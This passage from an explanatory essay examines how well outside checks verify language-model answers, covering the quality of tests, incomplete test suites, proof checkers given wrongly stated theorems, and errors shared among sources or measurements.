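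An outside check can therefore favor an answer that the model rarely gives. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes a system for puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. The system writes several candidate programs, runs them on the examples, and keeps those that reproduce the given results exactly. A program can pass this check even if most of the others follow a different rule.

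The odds formula also shows how much the quality of a check matters. Suppose X writes a program that has an 80% chance of being right. If a set of tests passes 99% of right programs and 5% of wrong ones, passing raises that chance to about 99%. If the tests instead pass half of the wrong programs, passing raises it only to about 89%, less than agreement from model Y did in the earlier example. Running the same tests again adds nothing, because the program will pass again.

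#### Incomplete tests

Tests can miss an error that nearly every sample contains. For example, a program that sorts a list but drops repeated items will pass any test whose list has no repeats. The puzzle system has a similar weakness, since two rules can fit all the examples and still give different answers to the puzzle.

Drawing more samples makes this problem worse when right answers are rare. Suppose one of 1,000 candidate programs is right, and it passes the tests along with 5% of the wrong ones. About 50 wrong programs will pass, so a program picked at random from those that passed has only a 2% chance of being right.

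It also matters who writes the tests. If a model misunderstands a task and writes tests based on the same misunderstanding, its program may pass all of them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software written and tested by AI, points out a related problem that adding more models as reviewers doesn't solve. The reviewers all judge the program against a specification they didn't write and can't question.

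#### Wrongly stated theorems

A proof checker such as Lean tests whether each step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. A valid proof passes even if the model finds it only once in a thousand attempts. However, the theorem may not express what the user meant, and the checker can't detect this. Suppose someone wants to prove that a sorting program works, but states only that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this theorem. The theorem also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

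#### Sources and measurements

Wittgenstein's traveler could call the station instead of picturing the timetable again. Consulting a source works if the source is right, covers the question and reaches the reader intact. A language model that does the searching and reading can fail at either step. Manrique and colleagues cite a study in which commercial legal research tools answered incorrectly between 17% and 33% of the time, even though they retrieved documents before answering.

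Measurements can share errors as well. If a scale adds two kilograms to everything, ten readings will agree closely and all be wrong. Another reading from that scale won't reveal the error, but one from a separately calibrated scale can.
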